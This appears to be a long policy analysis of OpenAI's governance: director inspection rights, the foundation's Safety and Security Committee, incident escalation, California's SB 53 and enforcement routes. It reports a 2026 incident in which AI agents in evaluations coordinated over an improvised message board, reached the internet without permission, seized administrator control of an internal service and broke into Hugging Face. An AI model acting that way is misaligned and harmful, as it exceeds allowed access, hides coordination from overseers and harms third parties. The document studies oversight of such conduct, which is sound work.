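Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder has to prove that their own purpose is proper.

*Kalisman v. Friedman* (Laster, 2013) is the leading modern statement of the right. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of its largest shareholder, an investment firm with about 13.9% of the stock. By his account, the other directors worked on a recapitalization in secret and told him that nothing was under way. The day before a special board meeting, the company sent him about 385 pages in eleven documents. The board approved the deal over his objection, and he sued.

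In one case, directors tried to keep their lawyers' advice from another member of the board. Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, ruled that they generally couldn't. He called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and held that a company can't choose which directors receive it. That right covers legal advice to the board, because the directors are joint clients of the board's lawyers. A company can't withhold information just because it fears a director might misuse it, since it can sue him if he does. Concrete evidence that he plans to misuse it might be enough.

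At OpenAI, any one of the nine directors could therefore ask for an incident log that had never been shared outside a research team. The request wouldn't need a vote of either board, and it wouldn't have to meet the reasonableness tests in paragraph 13.

But a director has this right only while on the board. *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III v. FairXchange* (Laster, 2023) describes a director, Ira Weiss, who formally asked for documents about a proposed sale of the company. Shareholders removed him the next day, and the company told him that his request was "no longer relevant". OpenAI's managers would find it harder to get a director removed, because that takes either the foundation's board or a two-thirds vote of shareholders.

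### When a director may tell the shareholder who chose him

Directors normally must keep a company's information confidential, but Delaware's courts make an exception for directors who represent an investor. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that the investor is "generally entitled to the same information as the director". He didn't have to apply this rule, because Kalisman had promised not to share privileged material with his firm. *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) pointed out that Laster's statement seemed to conflict with a 1993 opinion by William Allen, then the court's chief judge.

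Laster gave a fuller answer in the FairXchange case. Weiss sat on the board of FairXchange, a futures exchange, and was a partner in a venture capital firm whose funds owned about 15% of it. After the cryptocurrency company Coinbase bought FairXchange, the funds asked the court to determine the value of their shares. FairXchange refused to show them legal advice it had received while Weiss was a director. Laster ordered it to, because a company should expect an investor's representative to share what he learns with the investor. He added that Weiss, who was also managing the funds, "has only one brain" and so couldn't have kept the company's information out of that work. Laster included controlling shareholders among the investors who appoint directors to monitor a company.

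Nominating a director isn't enough to get this access. The investor Carl Icahn nominated Andrew Teno, who worked for one of Icahn's businesses, to the board of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. Icahn's side argued that these ties entitled it to the privileged information Teno had received. The court disagreed, according to Hughes Hubbard's *If You Have Someone Else's Stuff, You've Gotta Give It Back*.

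Taft's *Recent Restatement on Scope of Director Sharing of Company Information* lists two situations in which a director may share privileged communications with a shareholder:

- the shareholder has the right to designate the director, by contract or through its votes;
- the director also controls the shareholder or is one of its fiduciaries.

The foundation seems to qualify on both grounds. It has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the nine owe it fiduciary duties as members of its board. So unless an unpublished agreement restricts them, they may tell the foundation what they learn at the company, including the advice of the company's lawyers.

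This also helps Christiano, whose right to the company's board papers depends on an observer seat with unpublished terms. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists D'Angelo and Nakasone as members of the Safety and Security Committee, and they could brief him.

### What the company could still keep back

Laster recognized three ways for a company to limit what it must share with a director or the investor he represents, but two of them are poorly suited to OpenAI.

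Of the possible restrictions, a contract is the one that fits here. The company could have asked its directors to sign a confidentiality agreement that covers disclosures to the foundation, and nobody outside would know. If the restriction were in the Corporate Governance Guidelines, the foundation would have to approve any later change to it, but a separate policy for directors might not need that approval. The limits of such an agreement are also unsettled. Laster noted in *Kalisman* that courts had not fully determined whether a director can agree to terms that would lead him to breach his duties.

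A board can also openly form a committee that excludes the director, and the committee can hire its own lawyers and withhold their advice from that director. Giles's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors’ Right to Access Corporation Information* describes a dispute in which a director affiliated with a controlling shareholder wanted the communications of a special negotiating committee. At OpenAI, every known company director is also a foundation director, so the members of such a committee would still owe duties to the foundation. A committee free of those duties would need new company directors, and only the foundation can appoint them.

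The remaining limit applies once a director knows that he and the company are openly on opposite sides of a dispute. He can then no longer expect the company's lawyers to treat him as a client in that dispute. In *Kalisman*, Laster held that this point came on the day the other directors openly excluded Kalisman. He refused to set an earlier date because they had misled Kalisman.

If the foundation and the company disagreed over a halted release, the same nine people would be on both sides. They would at least need separate lawyers for each role, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the foundation's board has its own counsel.

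Directors are also liable if they use information for an improper purpose or let the investor do so. The table applies these rules to what a dual director might learn, assuming no confidentiality agreement exists. The answers are inferences from the cases.

| What the director learns | May the director tell the foundation? |
|---|---|
| A worrying safety result in the company's board papers | Yes |
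| An incident log, after asking management for it | Yes |
| Legal advice on the company's liability for a security breach | Probably yes |
| Legal advice on how to resist a demand from the foundation | Probably no, once the dispute is in the open |
| Unpublished financial results | Probably yes, but the foundation couldn't trade on them |
| A customer's secret plans, which the company has promised to protect | Only if the foundation needs them, and perhaps not then |

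Directors can most easily justify sharing safety information, because of the mission-only rule. A director would struggle to explain how withholding a test result that revealed a danger from the foundation served the mission.

The cases mostly concern what a director *may* share, and it is less clear whether a dual director *must* share anything. The duties of loyalty and care in paragraph 5 arguably require disclosure when the danger is serious, but no public document sets out a duty to report to the committee.

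### Whether the foundation knows what its directors know

After an accident, an attorney general might argue that the foundation already knew about the danger because one of its directors did. The FairXchange ruling doesn't settle this, because Laster made his remark about one brain to explain why the funds could see legal advice, not to decide what they knew.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, generally treats an organization as knowing what its agent knows if the fact is material to the agent's work for it. It makes exceptions for an agent who is acting against the organization's interests and for one who owes somebody else a duty not to disclose the fact. Courts generally apply similar reasoning to directors.

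If a dual director had heard about the AI agents' messages in May 2026, a court would probably treat the foundation as having known about them, because they were material to its oversight of safety and nothing in the public documents forbade the director to mention them. A court probably wouldn't treat the foundation as having known about a customer's product plans, which the company had promised to keep secret and which had no bearing on the foundation's work.

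Under this rule, if the chief executive, who is also a director of the foundation, learned of a serious safety failure and told nobody, the foundation might be treated in law as having known about it from that day, even though its other ten directors did not know. The exception for adverse agents might apply, but only if he had turned against the foundation's interests, which is hard to prove.

None of this helps the committee stop a release, because Kolter can act only on what he has actually heard. If anything, the rule gives the foundation a reason to require directors who sit on both boards to report safety problems to the committee promptly, since the foundation could be held responsible for what they know even if they don't report it.

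### The case for overlapping boards

OpenAI gives two reasons for the overlap: "to avoid fragmented governance", and to make the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together.

There is a reasonable argument for the first. A foundation board of outsiders would learn about the company from summaries, and might halt a harmless model or approve a dangerous one because it didn't understand the business. The two boards could also fight over documents. With overlapping boards, most of the foundation's directors hear about a crisis when the company's board does, and nobody has to send a request or argue about what is reasonable.

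More than four-fifths of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, while an ordinary parent company usually puts a few of its executives or directors on a subsidiary's board. By that measure, the foundation's directors are better informed about the company than most parents' directors are about a subsidiary.

### Why critics object

The nine directors hear the same presentations from the same managers at both boards. If the managers leave out a bad result, all nine miss it. A director who has just approved a plan at the company also has little reason to question it at the foundation.

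Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors would find it hard to keep the two roles apart. It wrote in 2025 that the foundation's power to hire and fire company directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the dual directors ended up loyal mainly to the company. They would have to dismiss themselves to replace the whole company board. If such a decision takes a majority of the foundation's full board, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine dual directors to join them.

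Altman's seat on the foundation's board is the most obvious problem. He runs the company and helps govern the charity that is meant to hold it to its mission. The other directors can't discuss his candor or performance privately unless he leaves the room. Directors can also carry information back to the company. If the foundation's board discussed a surprise inspection, nine of the people in the meeting would also be directors of the company, and one would be its chief executive. Altman has not been on the Safety and Security Committee since 2024, so the committee can at least discuss such plans without him.

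Critics also point to directors' commercial ties. The table combines those listed by Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card*.

| Director | Commercial ties |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Runs OpenAI; more than $2 billion in stakes across about nine companies that do business with it, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
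| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer; owns equity in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The *Report Card* calls some of these dealings self-dealing. It adds that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's record before any stock-market listing.

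Some of these ties should worry the foundation much more than others. A director with a large stake in a supplier gains if OpenAI keeps growing, and a long pause in training could hurt that supplier. A bank that uses OpenAI's models wants new features, but it also has a strong interest in the models' security. Vince was Goldman Sachs's chief risk officer, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so he should be able to recognize an incomplete risk report. None of these ties shows that a director has withheld anything from the foundation.

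The committee looks less conflicted than the full board. Of its five known or probable members, only D'Angelo appears in the table.

OpenAI describes every foundation director it lists except Altman as independent. Under paragraph 15 of the memorandum, the company's board decides whether a relationship could compromise a company director's judgment. The directors therefore judge one another's independence, and Not For Private Gain worries that they will interpret the standard too narrowly.

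The OpenAI Foundation conceded part of the critics' point when it announced Christiano's appointment, saying that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano has good reason to ask hard questions, since he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

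The two AI safety specialists on the board, Christiano and Kolter, don't have a director's right to documents. The nine who do are mostly executives, financiers and lawyers, who may not know which log or test to ask for unless Christiano or Kolter tells them.

### The annual training

Paragraph 21 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires dual directors to take annual training on the duties they owe to each board. The stated aim is to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". The company's Chief Compliance Officer provides the training together with outside lawyers who specialize in corporate and nonprofit governance.

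That aim fits the directors' work for the foundation and their safety decisions at the company. It fits less well when the company's board sets prices or raises money, because the directors may then weigh shareholders' interests too. Useful training would have to teach them to notice when a commercial question becomes a safety question.

The training would also need to cover what a director may tell the foundation, when to tell the committee, and what to do if the company's lawyers object. The memorandum doesn't mention any of this. It is also awkward that a company officer will be explaining to the foundation's directors how freely they can share the company's secrets. The outside lawyers may help, but paragraph 21 doesn't say that the foundation can choose them.

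Not For Private Gain presumes that OpenAI complies, though it found no public confirmation that the training took place and didn't expect any. It has asked the company to publish occasions when directors' two roles conflicted and what the directors decided, which would be more informative than confirmation of the training.

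## Whether incidents and employees' warnings reach the committee

A dual director can warn the Safety and Security Committee about an incident only if someone at the company has told the director first. The public agreements with the attorneys general don't require anyone to report incidents to the director or the committee. They also set no deadline for reporting to the committee and give employees no channel for contacting it. The point-by-point list of conditions in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review includes none of these provisions either.

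Between meetings and releases, the committee therefore depends on company policy and on managers' judgment of what it needs to know. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best available test of this arrangement, because OpenAI has published an account of what its staff noticed and when.

### Company policies on incidents and concerns

OpenAI handles incidents under an unpublished AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to the summary in its Frontier Governance Framework, staff who learn of a possible incident assess its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams", and OpenAI reports the incident to outside authorities by the legal deadline if the law requires it. The summary doesn't mention the committee, and "internal teams" wouldn't normally include a committee of the foundation's board. The full plan may still require staff to tell the committee about the worst incidents.

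The main document on employees' warnings is the Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) adopted in January. It encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team or use its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance then consults experts and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter. Otherwise it "may escalate the issue" to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the committee "as appropriate".

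Staff have a published route to the committee, but Compliance decides whether a concern gets that far. The policy gives employees no way to contact the committee directly and sets no deadline for passing a concern on.

The policy sets a stricter process for reports of misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days, normally gives an update within 30 days, and may notify its Audit Committee. Misconduct includes intentional violations of AI safety policies, so the stricter process should apply if an employee alleges that managers knowingly skipped a required test, but not if the employee merely thinks the test was inadequate.

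Researchers often disagree about safety, and a few part-time directors couldn't read every complaint. This justifies a lighter process in which Compliance filters the concerns, but it doesn't explain why the policy has no rule that sends the most serious ones to the committee.

The policy also calls the committee part of "the Company's Board of Directors", although it belongs to the foundation's board. This may just be loose wording, but it is an unfortunate mistake in the document that sets out where Compliance should send warnings. The same policy refers employees to the California attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues", but they have no published direct line to the committee.

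### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

The table below mostly follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The message board in the first two rows is the improvised channel the AI agents used to message each other.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did | What is known about the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unknown |
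| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Unknown |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Unknown |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations | Unknown |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI didn't notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face | Unknown, but the company had nothing to tell it about the break-in |
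| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Members could read the public post |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data | Unknown |
| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to the agents' activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day | Unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | Documented: the company was briefing it |
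| 24 July | OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident | Documented: the committee was overseeing the review |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report and a summary | The report describes its general role, not what it did |

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it didn't know which model had caused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A committee member who read the announcement on 16 July would have had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI unless they had already heard about the earlier incidents.

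No public document shows that the committee knew about any of those incidents before 21 July. Not For Private Gain doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about them, and has asked OpenAI how it kept the committee informed.

The committee probably didn't know about the message board when evaluations resumed on 7 July. Two groups of employees had noticed it by the end of June. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident, so they could hardly have told the committee about it. Someone else might have, perhaps from the team that noticed it in May, but there is no sign of this.

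The committee is more likely to have heard about the administrator-level compromise, because it was plainly serious and OpenAI opened a formal security incident. On 6 July, OpenAI told its supplier JFrog about part of the problem, a vulnerability in JFrog's software. The first documented briefing of the committee came 15 days later.

OpenAI accepts that its staff escalated the warnings poorly. Of its two accounts of 26 August, the technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". Both accounts discuss escalation within the company, but neither addresses whether anyone should have told the committee.

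The observer seat wouldn't have solved this, because the chair receives only what the company's directors receive. The committee's power to demand reports wouldn't have solved it either, because the committee had no apparent reason to ask about a message board.

### What the committee did in the investigation

The earliest evidence of the committee's involvement is in OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 21 July. The company had imposed strict controls on its research infrastructure, which slowed its research, and it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the controls and their effects. OpenAI updated the announcement several times, but it dated the July updates, and the sentence about the briefings seems to belong to the original text.

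The word "regularly" suggests that the briefings had already begun by the day after responders connected the agents to Hugging Face. If so, the company told the committee quickly once it knew it had a crisis. However, the sentence doesn't show when the committee first heard about the breach, or whether the briefings covered the warnings in May and June.

On 24 July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Four days later, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

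"Oversight" could mean anything from directing the investigation to listening to a weekly update. The technical report offers little help:

- The response teams "reported regularly" to executive leadership. The report doesn't mention a similar line to the committee.
- The closing passage places the investigation under OpenAI's "established safety governance processes" and describes the committee's general role, but doesn't attribute any finding or decision to it.
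- OpenAI's lawyers retained some of the outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike. This is common after a breach, but it could let the company treat some of the experts' findings as privileged legal advice.

An independent investigation could have established who learned about the early signs. OpenAI asked METR and another AI safety organization, Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Every early warning in the table came before that period, and OpenAI discovered the breach after it.

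These dates are reasonable because METR and Redwood were studying how the models behaved, and most of the important behavior occurred that week. But the committee can learn more from the weeks they left out, because people could still have prevented the breach then.

OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. The committee would benefit if someone independent of management did the review, or at least if the committee saw the evidence as well as the conclusions. The California attorney general's office and the Federal Trade Commission are both investigating, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and may find some of the answers before the committee does.

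### Whether a deadline would have helped

The table shows when each report would have been due if the agreements had required the company to tell the committee about safety incidents within a fixed time. It covers three possible deadlines. OpenAI dates the first sign only to around 26 May, so the table uses that date.

| Event | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's observations in May | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
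| Responders' findings on 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Administrator-level compromise found on 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. With a 24-hour deadline, the committee would have known about the compromise before the evaluations resumed, and could have argued that resuming them needed its approval under paragraph 9. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have found out a day after they resumed, but three days before the break-in. With a 15-day deadline, it might not have found out until after the break-in was over.

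Even a short deadline for reporting "serious" incidents might not have been enough, because it starts only when someone decides that an incident is serious. On 27 June, the on-call staff didn't think the evaluation even needed to stop. A rule listing specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, would have worked better. The team's observations in May would then have been reportable whether or not anyone understood their significance.

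Such a rule would produce false alarms, and the committee might start to ignore them. A short weekly list of minor events and immediate notice of the few most serious events would reduce this problem.

OpenAI is already writing similar rules for its own staff. In its technical report, it promised "severity-based escalation triggers" for attempts by a model to get around its restrictions and for unauthorized coordination between agents. OpenAI will also specify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. It expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

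The published description doesn't include the committee in any of these steps. Adding the committee would take little effort. The alert that makes responders pause a test could also go to Kolter, and OpenAI could require the people who approve restarts to tell him first.

### The internal reports that SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, creates a more formal route for employees' warnings. As enacted in 2025, it added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code, which requires large AI developers to have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from certain employees. It works as follows:

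1. An employee whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents makes a report. The employee must believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.
2. The developer gives the employee a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
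3. At least once a quarter, the developer shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It leaves out any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The third step should bring some warnings to the committee. If the company sends its board the quarterly material, paragraph 10 entitles Kolter to it, and committee members who are also company directors would receive it too. This is the only published rule under which employees' safety warnings reach the directors without managers choosing which ones to pass on.

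The law refers to the directors of the "large frontier developer", but OpenAI has several legal entities, and its Frontier Governance Framework makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, responsible for complying with the act. A limited liability company doesn't need to have directors. OpenAI could therefore send the reports to the people who run the subsidiary and argue that it had complied, although this would conflict with the law's apparent purpose of informing the company's top leaders. It isn't publicly known who receives the reports.

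Under the January 2026 Raising Concerns Policy, employees can report anonymously, and OpenAI promises to tell them when a review ends. The policy doesn't mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may cover these in another document.

The law would also have been a slow and uncertain way to warn the committee about the Hugging Face breach. It requires reports to be shared only once a quarter, so if OpenAI had shared its second-quarter reports in early May, a warning from later that month might not have reached the directors until September. The law also covers only catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). Someone who saw AI agents leaving each other notes in May may well not have considered it a risk of that scale.

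An employee who wrote directly to Kolter might have less protection than one who called the attorney general. SB 53 protects covered employees who report these dangers to:

- the attorney general or a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

Kolter isn't a company employee and doesn't manage its staff. He might count as a person with authority over them, but an employee would be taking a risk by relying on that. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which may cover a message to Kolter. Naming the committee in the policy as a permitted recipient would remove most of the doubt.

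SB 53 separately requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't require them to send a copy to a body like the committee.

Many worrying events don't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, another group of OpenAI's agents ran a message board on a German wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". If he is right, a company could comply with those laws without telling the state or the committee about such events.

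### The disclosure process of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in ways it didn't intend. It described the process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports with the framework, all on behavior it had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that the process is also for reporting safety issues internally.

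OpenAI had said earlier that month the process would cover incidents in training, evaluation and deployment. Including training and evaluation matters because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

The committee can also check what managers tell it by comparing each new public report with what its members had already heard. If they first learn about a serious incident from OpenAI's website, they know that internal reporting has failed. There may be many incidents to check, since one OpenAI employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain.

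But public disclosure is a poor substitute for telling the committee directly. Some of the first six reports may have been about events several months old, and a company will often want to finish investigating before it publishes. The committee needs to hear about incidents while it can still ask OpenAI to stop a test. The disclosure process is also voluntary, so OpenAI can change or abandon it.

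### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, three safety researchers wrote to the committee after OpenAI fired them. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the dismissals became public on 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later the three published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for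 safety at OpenAI". The letter describes its recipients as being on an "email thread", so the three apparently emailed it to them as well as publishing it.

They denied wrongdoing. They said Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. They said Wang, whom OpenAI had given access to an executive's email for recruiting, had accidentally opened a sensitive message there and reported it within minutes.

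Their larger concern was that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company;
- avoid developments that make its models' reasoning harder to monitor;
- reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organizations.

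OpenAI responded on 9 October, saying publicly that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It also sent staff a memo, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It is unclear whether the committee itself replied. OpenAI partly met the first request in November, when it announced its agreements with METR and three other assessors.

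The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. An employer can fairly punish someone for leaking secrets, even if that person works on safety. The three former employees and OpenAI each have an interest in defending their own actions.

The letter suggests that informal communication had worked fairly well, and it doesn't claim that managers had kept earlier warnings from the committee. The three wrote that they had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with "board members and the C-suite". Some researchers could evidently reach directors without going through Compliance.

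But employees will use informal contact like this only if they feel safe doing so. If the three are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee could lose its quickest source of warnings even if its formal rights stay the same. It would then rely more on Compliance and on SB 53's quarterly reports. The committee could offset some of this loss by giving staff an address for messages that only its members can read. It could reasonably cite Paragraph 13 when asking the company to set one up.

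The committee could also speak to the three researchers. Paragraph 13 gives the foundation access only to the company's employees, but nothing in the public agreements prevents the committee from interviewing former employees. The researchers may owe OpenAI a duty of confidentiality, which the company could waive. Two of the three had worked on an investigation that the committee was supposed to be overseeing, so it has a good claim to know why the company dismissed them, even if managers object that a dismissal is a personnel matter.

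## Who can enforce these rights, and how they could be changed

If the company's managers refuse to give the Safety and Security Committee the full log of an incident, the committee could withhold approval of the next model until they hand it over, which would probably work faster than a lawsuit. But the company might have no release planned, or might go ahead without approval, and then someone would have to enforce the foundation's rights. The foundation has the best legal claim, but it would find it hard to decide to sue.

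| Who acts | Where | What they must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation, under its contracts | Unknown; perhaps Delaware's Court of Chancery or arbitration | The contract covers the log and the company refused it | Nine of the eleven directors who would decide also sit on the company's board |
| The foundation, by replacing company directors | No court | Nothing, on the public text | The nine would be replacing themselves |
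| A single company director | Court of Chancery | That the request relates to the director's position | Willingness to sue colleagues |
| California's attorney general | San Francisco Superior Court | A breach of the memorandum or of charity law | The company didn't sign the memorandum |
| Delaware's attorney general | Probably the Court of Chancery | A breach of duty by the foundation's directors, or a broken condition | No publicly known disputes clause |
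| Shareholders, under section 367 | Court of Chancery | A 2% stake, and a failure by directors to balance interests | The claim doesn't enforce the foundation's contracts |

### The foundation against the company

The foundation would probably sue for breach of the services agreement or the approval contract. Damages would not help it, so it would ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. Delaware courts require clear and convincing evidence for such an order, and terms definite enough to enforce, but "reasonable services and resources" is not very definite.

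Under the rule on disagreements in paragraph 13, the foundation's board could first determine that the mission requires the log. A judge would then mainly have to decide whether that determination was reasonable, which is easier than deciding what a charity needs from an AI developer.

If the company released a model that the committee had halted, the foundation could ask for an emergency injunction. It would have to show that it was likely to win the case and that waiting would cause harm a court couldn't repair later. Such harm should be fairly easy to show if the committee considered the model dangerous.

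Authorizing the lawsuit is the harder problem, because the nine dual directors would be suing a company they help to run, over a refusal they might have approved. If all nine stepped aside, Kolter and Christiano probably couldn't act alone, because a Delaware board normally needs a majority of its members for a quorum. The board could solve this by giving the two of them authority over disputes with the company, and money for their own lawyers. It would be sensible to do this before a dispute starts, because afterwards the nine would have a conflict of interest when they voted on it. The 2024 board consent may already give the committee some of this authority.

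Individual directors may have more options than the board. Any dual director could sue for the log under a company director's inspection rights.

Kolter and Christiano can't do that, but they might be able to sue as directors of the charity. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites a 1964 California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, on the attorney general's power over charitable assets. The decision also allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority. A California court might not extend this to a Delaware nonprofit, because courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal disputes.

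### California's attorney general

The California memorandum is a signed agreement, and under paragraph 24 the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes about it. Both parties consented to that court's jurisdiction, so the foundation couldn't insist on a Delaware court.

The foundation would probably lose if it argued that the memorandum only describes how the parties expected the new structure to look. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the numbered terms, and several of those terms, such as the annual reports and the regular meetings, can only be continuing promises. The argument has some support, because the California Attorney General's text calls the terms "Representations", which the office "understands" the recapitalization will implement.

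A more serious difficulty is that most of the information has to come from the company, which isn't a party to the memorandum. The attorney general could ask the court to make the foundation use its own powers, for example by suing under the services agreement or replacing directors who obstruct it. The memorandum lists no penalties, so the judge would decide the remedy.

Charity law gives the attorney general a second basis for acting. The foundation signed the memorandum, whose recitals describe it as an out-of-state nonprofit that the attorney general supervises under California's charity-supervision statute. The attorney general could therefore investigate whether the foundation's directors are protecting its assets, which include its contractual rights against the company.

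The office also kept the option of reopening the deal. Its promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and paragraph 28 reserves all the office's rights. In principle, it could seek a much larger change. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that advocates called the agreement full of holes. They wanted OpenAI's assets moved to an independent nonprofit and pointed to Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. A court would be reluctant to order anything like this over one withheld log, particularly since investors have put in $122 billion since the recapitalization.

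### Delaware's attorney general

Delaware issued a different kind of document, a Statement of No Objection, in which Attorney General Kathy Jennings told the foundation that she would not object to the recapitalization, on the condition of certain commitments, which she had secured. Her public summary doesn't mention a court for disputes. The statement itself may specify one, because Not For Private Gain describes the remaining terms of the two states' documents as mostly "standard contractual provisions".

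Jennings may not need a contract claim, because the Delaware Department of Justice represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. She could sue the foundation's directors for breach of duty if they let the company ignore the committee. She would have to show more than poor judgment, since Delaware courts defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith. That deference would probably protect directors who had no conflict of interest and decided against suing the company after considering it. A court might look more closely at the decision of the nine directors who sit on both boards, because they have a conflict.

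### What the attorneys general receive

An attorney general can only act on a refusal that they know about. The public documents don't require anyone to tell either office that the company has refused the foundation information. California is entitled to the following:

| What California receives | Paragraph | When |
|---|---|---|
| The approval contract and any material amendments | 9 | "Promptly" |
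| Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | 11 | In advance, with no minimum period |
| Meetings with members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee | 18 | Twice a year |
| Meetings with senior people from the company | 18 | Quarterly, or more often if needed |
| Notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of California | 19 | At least 21 days ahead |

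Delaware has parallel paragraphs on the approval contract, the meetings and the 21-day notice, though not on moving the headquarters.

California is most likely to hear about a refusal at the meetings, for which OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations." But the foundation directors who must make themselves available are members of the Mission & Strategy Committee, not the safety committee. The office could also ask to see Kolter, and it would be odd for the foundation to refuse. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often the meetings happen or what they cover.

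The 21-day notice has stricter terms: it must include all material facts, and under paragraph 20 an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't begin. The attorney general can request more information and hire experts at the foundation's expense. Kolter's committee would benefit from the same rule for model releases, so that its review period began only when it had the complete test results.

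However, notice doesn't let California veto a transaction, so if it objected to one, it would have to persuade the foundation to withhold its consent or go to court within the 21 days.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

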